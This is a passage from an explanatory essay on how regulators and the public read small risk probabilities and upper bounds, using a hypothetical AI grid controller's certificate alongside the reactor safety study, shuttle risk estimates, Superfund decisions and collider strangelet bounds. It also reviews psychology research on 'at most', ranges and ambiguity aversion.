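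The reviewers were harshest about the Executive Summary, which the public and policy makers read far more widely than any other part. They found its tone "soothing" and thought it gave too little sense of the uncertainty or of the full consequences of an accident. Critics of the draft had often suggested labelling the deaths in its graphs "early fatalities", but the study's staff did not respond. Several critics had also asked for the graphs to show where recorded accidents ended and extrapolation began, but the staff did not make this correction.

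### The commission withdraws its endorsement

On 18 January 1979, the commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement accepting these findings (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable. It still supported wider use of such calculations. Staff could use them to compare designs, for example, but had to show the wide uncertainty in any comparison between the study's overall results and other dangers. Staff could send out the summary only with the Lewis review and the new statement attached.

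The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a 1979 television broadcast, was blunter. It told viewers that the commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report, not just its summary, and that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had also reviewed the study, more favourably. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the numerical results were probably too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4.

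About ten weeks after the policy statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Lewis review mentions 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. Over that many reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt is about 3% at the original estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 12% at four times that rate, which is close to EPRI's worst case. The accident is therefore evidence that the original estimate was too low, but a single event cannot show by how much.

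The method remained in use after the controversy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a draft successor study of five plants in 1989. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the commission, treats the 1975 work as the introduction of risk assessment to reactor regulation.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Managers and engineers at NASA, the US space agency, disagreed about the probability of losing a space shuttle and its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven crew members. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

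Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied at least as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The higher estimates drew on experience. For the separate booster rockets, a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 probably could not be achieved.

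NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle had a crew, they argued, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also wrote that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probability, but NASA's own engineers thought failure much more likely than the officials did. Feynman suggested that managers either wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

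Officials also misread a safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster a third of the way in, and tests had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was three times as deep. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that engineers did not understand what was happening.

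The shuttle's later record supports the engineers. A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, as Big Think recounts. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million.

The 1 in 100,000 figure looked like a calculated risk but may have been a goal. None of this shows that managers misunderstood what the figure means. A regulator who receives "3 in a million" for the grid controller also can't tell whether it is a calculated risk or a goal unless the company shows how it got the number.

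### Risk and politics at hazardous waste sites

Nuclear power and the shuttle are single cases, whereas *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) examines 130 decisions under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. At each site, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials choose a target for the lifetime cancer risk that may remain after the cleanup.

The targets depended largely on political factors and on biases in how officials perceived risk. The Independent Institute's review of the two economists' book lists environmental groups, legislators' voting records and voter turnout among the political pressures. The biases were consistent with anchoring, where a number people already have in mind influences their judgment, and with the availability heuristic, where people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Officials also treated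 risks to possible future residents near a site as they treated risks to current ones. Politics also affected how much the agency spent per cancer case prevented, especially in the least efficient cleanups.

Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) calculated in *How costly is “clean”?* that at most of the 150 sites they studied, cleanup would prevent fewer than 0.1 expected cancer cases and cost more than $100 million per case prevented. The risk figures rested on cautious assumptions, and EPA guidance describes such figures as upper bounds, so cleanup may prevent even fewer cancers.

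Some decisions that look like poor judgement may result from the law. According to the Independent Institute's review, the rules make the agency act on the risk to an individual. In the review's example, 1,000 people at site A each face a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, while 40,000 people at site B each face a risk of 1 in 10,000. Cleaning up either site costs $200 million. The rules put site A first, even though cleaning up site B would prevent four expected cases instead of one, so an official who chooses site A may still understand both probabilities.

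Other researchers found the agency's decisions more sensible. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper examined over 100 sites and found that the agency preferred permanent solutions, such as burning contaminated soil, but not regardless of cost. They found little evidence that the social and economic make-up of the surrounding community affected this trade-off. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund*, which covers 110 sites, similarly reports that the agency balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. The two findings may not be independent, because the research teams seem to overlap. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* criticizes Hamilton and Viscusi for measuring benefits mainly by the cancers a cleanup prevents.

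Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, argue more generally that government policies are subject to the same irrationalities they are meant to correct. The Superfund evidence fits that argument, but it cannot show whether regulators misread the probabilities or were responding to political pressure or a legal duty.

### Few direct tests

Few experiments give officials a probability and check their answers. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave American federal magistrate judges a case in which a barrel broke loose and hit a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The chance that the workers had been careless was only about 8%, because careful work was much more common. About 40% of the judges chose the range containing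 this answer, and about as many chose the highest range, above 75%.

The judges had to combine several probabilities, so their answers are weak evidence about whether they can tell 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000. Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), tested legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the framing of a risky choice strongly affected their answers, but the probabilities were not tiny. Experiments with professional insurers have mainly tested how they price imprecise risks.

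Nobody appears to have run the most relevant test, which is to give some safety regulators a bound of 3 in a million and others a bound of 30 in a million, then compare their decisions. Regulators may well interpret such numbers better than the public, since they can ask for explanations and see many cases, but this is an assumption.

### Limits that regulators use

A numerical limit partly solves the problem of evaluating a tiny probability, because the regulator can compare the probability with the limit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out three bands of risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

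| Band | A person's risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity cannot go ahead except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Operators must cut the risk further unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Regulators usually ask for no further cuts |

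The grid controller's bound of 3 in a million is just above the lowest band, but the two aren't directly comparable. The bands concern one person's risk of death, whereas the certificate concerns a blackout that kills at least one person somewhere on the grid. If the grid serves a million people and a deadly blackout kills ten of them, the average person's risk is at most 3 in 100 billion per year. Almost any rare accident would pass such a test if it threatened a large enough population. The British guidance therefore has a separate criterion for disasters: an accident that kills 50 or more people should not happen more often than 1 in 5,000 per year.

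The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals in 1986. The first is that an average person near a plant should have a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. WASH-1400 put the risk from all accidents at 1 in 1,600 per year, which would make the limit about 0.6 in a million per year. The second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The commission later added a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to the core. Aviation regulators also use numerical limits, but tie them to phrases such as "extremely improbable".

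### Mean, percentile or upper bound?

A regulator who sets a limit must also decide which figure to compare with it. Suppose engineers describe their uncertainty about a yearly accident probability with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Their median is 1 in a million and their 95th percentile is 10 in a million, so they see a 5% chance that the true figure is higher than that. If the regulator's limit is 5 in a million, the median is below the limit but the 95th percentile is above it.

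| Figure compared with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in a million | Pass |
| Mean | 2.7 in a million | Pass |
| 95th percentile | 10 in a million | Fail |

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread on the logarithmic scale. Here σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4, so the mean is about 2.7 times the median. The mean is below the limit, but the engineers' distribution gives a 12.5% chance that the true figure is above it. If they kept the median and raised the 95th percentile to 20 in a million, the mean would rise to about 5.3 in a million and exceed the limit.

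WASH-1400 shows that this matters in practice. Suppose its core-melt figure of 1 in 20,000 was the median of a lognormal distribution, and the 95th percentile was 5 times higher. The mean would then be about 1 in 12,000, which meets the later guideline of 1 in 10,000. If the 95th percentile was 10 times higher, the mean would be about 1 in 7,500, which exceeds the guideline. So if the report understated its uncertainty, as the Lewis review complained, correcting this could have changed whether the figure met the guideline, even if the median was right.

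The US commission chose the mean for its 1986 goals. A regulator cannot apply that rule directly to the grid certificate, because a credal set has no mean until someone assigns weights to the models. But no choice of weights can raise the mean above the upper probability of 3 in a million, so if the controller's upper probability meets a limit, its mean does too.

A system that meets a limit on its average probability can still fail the same limit on its upper probability. With a limit of 2 in a million, the controller passes on its equal-weight average of 1.14 in a million but fails on its upper probability. A regulator who applies a limit designed for averages to upper probabilities makes the rule stricter, perhaps without intending to. To avoid this, the limit has to specify which probability it applies to, as in "no retained world model may give a probability above 5 in a million per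 system-year".

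## What do readers take from "at most"?

When a rule names the upper probability, regulators know which figure to check. Most other people will see that figure in a sentence, as "at most 3 in a million" or "less than 3 in a million". These are single-bound statements, which give only one end of a range. Taken literally, they allow any value from zero up to the bound, but people rarely read them that way. Some treat the bound as an estimate, which makes the danger look greater than the evidence supports. Others are reassured and forget that the true figure may be as high as the bound.

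### Why a bound looks like an estimate

In conversation, people expect speakers to say as much as they know, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, applies it to climate forecasts. "At least 1.5 degrees" of warming could literally mean 5 degrees, but listeners expect something like 1.7, because a scientist who expected 5 would have named a higher minimum. Similarly, engineers who thought the controller's risk was 0.02 in a million would have written "at most 0.02 in a million". A reader who sees "at most 3 in a million" will therefore put the true figure close to 3.

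This inference fails for the grid certificate because the 3 comes from model C alone. If model A is right, the reader's guess is about 150 times too high. But there is little evidence that people reason this way about upper bounds. Teigen derives the expectation from the conversational rule and notes that researchers have rarely studied what one-sided estimates mean to people.

Dropping "at most" would probably make matters worse, because readers may take a bare number to mean "at least" that number. In *When Half Is at Least 50%*, Mandel and Kelly (2024) gave people forecasts about 1,000 displaced civilians, such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and asked exactly how many would survive. Other participants read that half would die and were asked how many would die. If "half" means exactly half, both groups should answer 500. In three experiments with 2,088 people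 in total, the answers fitted "at least half" better. In two of the experiments, people who were better with numbers were more likely to answer this way, so Mandel and Kelly regard it as a normal inference from language rather than an error.

Mandel and Kelly add that, under most linguistic theories, people don't read a number as "at most" that number by default. A journalist who shortens the certificate to "3 in a million" can't count on readers to supply the missing words, and some readers may understand "at least 3 in a million". That last possibility is a guess, since Mandel and Kelly tested numbers of people, not small probabilities.

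### Why a bound sounds reassuring

If a product costs between $100 and $150, a shop assistant can truthfully say "more than $100" or "less than $150". Teigen points out that the first makes the product sound expensive and the second makes it sound affordable, even though $100 is the smaller number. This property of a phrase is called directionality, and words such as "unlikely" have it too.

Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, studied how people interpret such bounds in three experiments with climate forecasts. In one task, people suggested reasons for a forecast that a glacier might shrink to half its present size. Those who read that the chance was "over 30%" mostly explained why the ice would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly explained why the melting would slow down. A 40% chance fits both forecasts, and the more reassuring one contained the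 higher number. Participants also thought that "possible" better suited outcomes given a chance of more than 30%, 50% or 70%, and that "uncertain" better suited outcomes given a chance of less than those figures.

Single bounds can also suggest a trend. Hohle and Teigen found that people could take "over" as a sign that the forecast probability was rising and "under" as a sign that it was falling. In earlier work by Teigen, people expected tomorrow to be warmer than today when they heard that the temperature would be "above" some value, and colder when they heard "below". A resident who reads "less than 3 in a million" might likewise think the controller is getting safer, although the certificate contains no information about that.

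"Less than" conveys a stronger message than "more than" because it is the less usual choice. In *Framing of imprecise quantities*, Halberg and Teigen (2009) found in three studies that lower limits, such as "more than", were generally more frequent and that people considered them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. One reason is that a larger amount includes the smaller ones, so anyone who has earned $60,000 has also earned $50,000. "More than" can therefore be a neutral approximation, whereas "less than" works like a negation. In one of Teigen's examples, an academic with "less than 40 papers" sounds like someone who should have written more.

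Hohle and Teigen's forecasts had probabilities of tens of per cent, roughly 100,000 times the controller's bound, so their results may not apply to the certificate. The general preference for "more than" does not extend to very small numbers, and if "less than" is the ordinary way to describe a tiny amount, readers may not notice that the writer chose it. Many people also treat 3 in a million as zero, so the phrase can do little to reassure them further. But readers who cannot judge the number may rely on the phrase even more.

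The direction of a phrase could also affect how people judge a forecast after an accident. Teigen (2025) describes an experiment in which one forecaster called it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a different group imagined that the price did reach $20, two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster was more right. If a deadly blackout happened, the public might judge "at most 3 in a million" to have been wrong, although a single blackout would not contradict it.

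Teigen reports that speakers seem to agree less when one gives a lower bound and the other an upper bound, even if their estimates are compatible. For example, a company that announces "at most 3 in a million" and a campaigner who warns of "at least 0.02 in a million" may seem to disagree even if both are describing the same three models.

### "At most" and "less than"

"At most 3 in a million" includes 3 in a million, while "less than 3 in a million" excludes it. Model C gives exactly 3 in a million, so if model C is right, "less than 3 in a million" is false. The difference hardly matters as a quantity, but it could decide an application, because the controller passes if the legal limit is "no more than 3 in a million" and fails if it is "less than 3 in a million".

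Teigen suggests that bounds such as "at most" may also seem more exact and trustworthy than phrases such as "less than", because people normally use them for narrower ranges. This applies mainly to a fixed quantity that somebody doesn't know precisely, such as the distance between two cities. For a quantity that varies, such as the price of a flight between them, people gave wider ranges with "minimum" and "maximum" than with "more than" and "less than". Engineers may think of the controller's risk as fixed but unknown, while residents may think of it as varying with every storm. The case for "at most" therefore rests on its accuracy. "At most" and "less than" both set upper limits, and there is little reason to expect "at most" to prevent false reassurance.

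### Cancer risks that "may be as low as zero"

The EPA has long experience with upper bounds on small risks. Animal experiments and studies of human populations cannot measure the cancer risk from a very low dose of a chemical, so agency scientists fit a curve to the results at higher doses and extend it downward. In its guidelines on cancer risk, EPA (1986) described the result of its standard method as a "plausible upper limit" that was not necessarily a realistic prediction. It added that the true risk was unknown and "may be as low as zero".

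The guidelines required staff to state the whole range and never to give the number alone. Staff also had to round the number to one significant figure and attach a rating of the evidence. For example, they would write a lifetime risk of 2 in 10,000 from a "probable human carcinogen" as 2 × 10⁻⁴ [B2]. EPA replaced this text with its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005).

The 1986 wording included a clear warning against treating the bound as an estimate. But the same guidelines allowed staff to express a risk as the number of extra cancers per year in the exposed population. If a million people each have a lifetime risk of at most 2 in 10,000, the expected number of extra cancers is at most 200, or about 3 a year over 70 years. That calculation is valid as long as the result is reported with "at most" and the warning that the number may be zero. Without them, the upper limit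 of 200 cancers reads as a forecast.

Nichols and Zeckhauser write in *Perils of Prudence* that the agency's administrator and political deputies usually heard only the plausible upper bound, and rarely the range or the most likely value. Most of them knew that the figures were meant to be upper bounds, but this would not have helped much when they needed an expected number of cancers to weigh against the cost of a rule, because the bound was usually the only number they had.

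Critics thought this distorted policy. A 1991 analysis from the Cato Institute argued that worst-case assumptions could overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude and draw money towards trivial dangers. It also objected that the assumptions hid a margin of safety inside an apparently scientific number, when accountable officials should choose that margin. An appendix to a National Academies report describes the agency's choices more favourably, as scientifically plausible assumptions that also protect health.

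Much of this dispute depends on what the number is for. An upper bound suits an official who wants to be sure that a pollutant stays below some level of harm, but it is a poor basis for ranking pollutants. Suppose a well-studied chemical causes 40 to 50 cancers a year and a poorly studied one causes anywhere from 0 to 100. Ranking by upper bounds puts the poorly studied chemical first, though it may cause no cancers. A regulator who ranked AI systems by their certified bounds would have the same problem.

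### A bound on destroying the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of its own kind. After a newspaper reported the fear, the laboratory announced that there was "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. Physicists then calculated upper bounds on its probability.

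In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated the risk from cosmic rays (fast particles from space), which collide naturally in much the same way as particles in a collider. If those collisions often produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside newly formed stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, they calculated that the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet was at most 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance was at most 2 in a billion per year, or 0.02 in a million over the collider's planned ten years.

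Dar and colleagues were too reassured by the bound they had calculated. They said that they had deliberately overestimated the danger, yet they concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. Over 500 million years, a risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to one expected catastrophe, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

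The laboratory's own panel made a similar mistake. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues derived bounds from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. Kent reports that the first version gave several bounds, depending on the assumptions. One was about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, and the panel thought that even this left "a comfortable margin of error".

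The panel also didn't state how confident it was in those bounds. In a note added in 2015, Kent explains that each bound is the risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk as high as the bound. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

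Kent mainly objected that the bounds looked small only because the panel and Dar and colleagues had left out the size of the loss. With a world population of 6 billion, a probability of 0.02 in a million corresponds to 120 expected deaths. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero and, if current theory was correct, was zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true probability equalled the bound. He thought nobody would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

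People can use this test without mistaking the bound for an estimate, because it doesn't require them to believe that the true risk is that high. A regulator could apply it to the grid controller by asking whether they would approve it if they knew the risk was exactly 3 in a million. If they would, it doesn't matter how far below the bound the true risk is. If they wouldn't, they have a good reason to ask for more evidence, and a refusal would not show that they had misunderstood the certificate.

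Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the 0.02 in a million bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection would be fair if Kent had predicted 120 deaths, but Kent gave 120 as an upper limit. Others proposed accepting an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent put at roughly 1 in a billion per year or somewhat more. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

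The Brookhaven panel, Jaffe and colleagues, changed its report after Kent's criticism. It tightened the bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The panel now based its case on physical theory, which it thought ruled out a disaster even without the bounds. It also showed that the bound from exploding stars could fail if some strangelets decayed in space before reaching a star but still lasted long enough in a laboratory to do harm.

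This is a strong defence of the collider's safety, but it doesn't answer Kent's complaint about the public message. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no effort to publicise the revised case. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson notes that media interest faded after the first reassuring reports. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001), Calogero thought concern for public relations had influenced some of the analyses. He wanted a second team of experts to try to prove that the experiments were dangerous.

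Kent also describes an older case with the same number as the grid certificate. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million. He reportedly added that calculations had put it slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suspected that Compton had made the figure up and considered it far too high. Three in a million was at most the risk Compton would tolerate, but "slightly less than three in a million" sounds like an estimate of the actual risk.

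### Rewording the grid certificate

Teigen advises communicators to word a message in more than one way, so that one phrase draws attention to what another leaves out. He also recommends full sentences, because a bound quoted out of context can give the wrong impression. The table applies this advice to the controller, and its judgements are extrapolations.

| Wording | Could readers take 3 in a million as the estimate? | Could it reassure them too much? |
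|---|---|---|
| "Less than 3 in a million" | Yes | Yes |
| "At most 3 in a million" | Yes | Yes |
| "Could be as high as 3 in a million" | Yes | Less likely |
| "At most 3 in a million, and perhaps far lower" | Less likely | Yes, probably more than "at most" alone |
| "Perhaps far below 3 in a million, but the engineers cannot rule out 3 in a million" | Less likely | Less likely |

The agency's phrase "may be as low as zero" would not suit the controller, because even model A gives a risk above zero. "Perhaps far lower" is accurate but vague, and it encourages readers to assume the best. The last wording in the table limits that effect by ending with the possibility that the true risk equals the bound.

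Explaining where the number came from could also keep readers from assuming that the engineers know roughly where the true value lies. The certificate could read: "Our three models give different estimates of the chance that the controller causes a deadly blackout. The highest is 3 in a million per system-year. The true figure may be much lower, but we cannot rule out the highest estimate." If a newspaper printed only the second sentence, readers could still infer from "the highest" that other estimates were lower. But the word may also draw attention to the danger and alarm some people.

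Researchers could give each version to a different group and ask for a best guess at the probability, to see whether people treat the bound as an estimate. They could also ask for reasons why a blackout might or might not happen, as Hohle and Teigen did with the glacier.

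## What do readers take from a range?

The grid certificate could give both ends of the range: "The chance that the controller causes a deadly blackout is between 0.02 and 3 in a million per system-year." Readers would no longer have to guess how low the risk might be, as they do with "at most 3 in a million". They would still have to guess where in the range the true figure lies, and the engineers can't tell them, because the evidence doesn't favor one model over another. Most people make this guess without noticing, and they make it in different ways.

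### Why the range has no middle

Treating every value in the range as equally likely, which may seem fairest, gives different results on different scales. Engineers can express the same blackout risk as a probability, as a power of ten or as the average number of years between blackouts, and values spread evenly on one of these scales are spread very unevenly on the others.

| What the reader spreads evenly | Chance that the risk is above model B's 0.4 in a million | Average risk |
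|---|---|---|
| The probability | 87% | 1.5 in a million |
| The power of ten | 40% | 0.6 in a million |
| The years between blackouts | 4% | 0.1 in a million |

In the first row, the range from 0.02 to 3 in a million is 2.98 wide, and 2.6 of that lies above 0.4, which gives 87%. In the last row, the average wait runs from 333,000 to 50 million years. The risk is above 0.4 in a million only when the wait is shorter than 2.5 million years, and those waits make up about 4% of the range. All three readers think they have assumed nothing, but their answers run from 4% to 87%.

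A bell curve, with the middle values most likely, needs a further assumption about where the peak is. It could be the midpoint of 1.51 in a million, the geometric mean of 0.24 or model B's 0.4. Model B's estimate lies between the other two, but that doesn't make it more probable. People who have studied statistics may expect a peak because many of the ranges they know, such as the 95% interval around a poll result, come from a bell-shaped distribution. But the controller's range is only the lowest and highest of three estimates, and a value inside it, such as 1.7 in a million, may not be the result of any model.

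### The distributions people imagine

In three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) asked people how likely they thought the different values in a numerical range were. The answers varied widely, and the pattern was similar whether the range described an outcome or a probability. Some people thought all the values were equally likely, while others pictured something close to a bell curve. People who were better with numbers and people who saw a best estimate along with the range were more likely to picture a bell curve. Simple graphics made the answers more alike.

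Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory treat the best estimate as a cue to the correct interpretation of a range, which suits forecasts that have a most likely value. A best estimate on the grid certificate would mislead readers by suggesting a most likely value, which the three models don't provide.

Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, found a different effect of number skills. They told 200 students the average yearly rainfall of an invented town and the chance that a year's total would fall within a certain distance of it, such as a 95% chance of being within 12 inches. The students then estimated the chances for narrower ranges, with less than 20 seconds for each answer. If rainfall follows a bell curve, the chance of being within 6 inches is about 68%. Halving the 95% because the range is half as wide gives about 48%, which is the answer for a flat distribution.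 Students with better number skills were more accurate overall but also more likely to give answers that fitted a flat distribution. The two studies used different tasks, and the conflict may come from the time pressure in this one. Either way, a regulator can't assume that numerate readers will all picture the same distribution.

The students also did worse with 95% ranges than with the narrower 75% ranges, more often inferring a distribution that was flat or too spread out. Ranges that cover nearly every possibility seem to be harder to interpret, and the controller's range covers every model the engineers kept.

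In American experiments on climate change and gun laws, people who read an ambiguous range tended to imagine a distribution that suited their existing views. Differences in number skills and reasoning ability did not explain this, but the effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. The range on the controller's certificate would allow a supporter to assume 0.02 in a million and an opponent to assume 3 in a million. Adding a sentence such as "the evidence does not show which of these figures is closest to the truth" might reduce the effect, although the researchers were explaining a different kind of range.

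### Wide ranges and certainty

A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrow range inside it, but many people trust the narrow one more. In five experiments, reported in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed 923 people forecasts from two teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees and the other 2.2 to 5.4 degrees. Most people said the wide forecast conveyed more uncertainty. When asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one, although it must be correct whenever the narrow one is, and about 25% chose the narrow one.

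In a sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read explanations of both ways of thinking. On average, they found it somewhat more natural to link a wide range with uncertainty about the outcome than with a better chance of being right. This makes some sense, because a forecaster who knows more can usually be more precise. Løhre and colleagues also found that people thought the team that gave the narrower range had more expertise.

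A company that looks for fewer models can already end up with a lower bound, and a narrow range could also make its engineers look more competent. A rival that reported 0.3 to 0.5 in a million would seem to know more than the grid team, even if its range was narrow only because it hadn't looked for a model like C.

Forecasters can correct the impression by stating how likely the range is to contain the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, described two geologists, one giving a narrower range than the other. When the geologists gave no probabilities, 88% of participants thought the one with the narrow range was more certain. In another experiment, the geologists gave a probability of 50% for the narrow range and 90% for the wide one, and 87% of participants thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. The grid engineers can't currently do this because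 they can't determine from the three models how likely it is that the true figure lies between 0.02 and 3 in a million.

### What happens when a forecast goes wrong

Teigen and colleagues also asked people to rate how correct the geologists' forecasts were once the lava or floodwater had stopped. People treated the ends of a range as the boundary between a right and a wrong forecast. When a geologist predicted that lava would most likely travel 30 km, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 55, people rated the forecast about as correct if the lava reached 55 km as if it reached 45, but much less correct if it reached 65. In the flood experiment, the narrow range had a stated chance of only 50% of containing the outcome, but people still judged it mostly wrong when the water stopped outside it.

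Nobody can measure the probability of a deadly blackout as a geologist can measure lava, but engineers may later revise their estimate of it. If the pattern carries over, the public would think the certificate was right if a new analysis put the risk at 2.9 in a million and wrong if it put the risk at 3.1. The wording of the upper end also matters. When people read that an outcome "can" reach some value, they thought even higher outcomes were consistent with the forecast. Saying that the risk "can be 3 in a million" might spare the engineers some criticism, but only because readers would no longer see 3 as a limit.

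A range may slightly protect the forecaster's reputation if a blackout happens. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), people read mock intelligence reports that combined a written account of the evidence with a probability. In hindsight, they tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the report had given a range instead of a single figure. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) found no such advantage. Its participants read that a flood or forest fire had a "20%" or "10–30%" likelihood of spreading a certain distance, and then learned that it had. The expert lost about as much credibility with either format, and a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference. A terrorist attack may invite more blame than a flood, which could explain the different results.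 The probabilities in both studies were thousands of times higher than the controller's.

Research on intelligence forecasts offers another reason to give a range. Dieckmann (2007) found in his dissertation, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, that people's views of a threat depended more on the written account than on the stated probability. In the later studies, the account seemed to have less influence when the probability was a range. A company's account of how its controller works could similarly influence readers more than the probability beside it, and a range might reduce that influence. But in one of the studies, people found a range more useful for higher probabilities and a single figure more useful for lower ones, which counts against ranges for tiny risks.

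### The price of imprecision

People often dislike imprecise probabilities even when they understand them. If a red ball wins a prize, most people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Whether it appears depends on how high the probability is and on whether people stand to gain or lose. For small chances of a loss, which is the controller's case, studies usually find aversion. Hogarth and Kunreuther observed it in the prices set by participants, some of them professional actuaries, who acted as insurance buyers or insurance firms.

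Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (who insure other insurers). The prices set by all three groups showed ambiguity aversion, and also seemed to depend on the expected loss and the fear of insolvency. Insurers may also respond to ambiguity by limiting or refusing cover. Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical contracts, so it is a better guide to the direction of price changes than to their size in a real market.

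Charging a higher premium when the probability is uncertain can make business sense. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if a controller causes a deadly blackout. The expected claim is $20 a year under model A and $3,000 under model C. An insurer that gave the three models equal weight would expect to pay $1,140 a year and might charge a little more. If model C is right, it would lose an average of about $1,860 a year per policy. Selling many independent policies makes total claims more predictable when the probability is known, but selling 1,000 of these policies would not even out the loss, because the insurer would have made the same mistake on every one.

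A resident who worries more about "0.02 to 3 in a million" than about a firm "1.14 in a million" may have good reason to. The higher figure could be correct, and if so, it applies to every controller that the models describe. This greater worry about an uncertain risk, called ambiguity aversion, is therefore weak evidence that a reader has misunderstood the certificate.

### Disagreement or vagueness?

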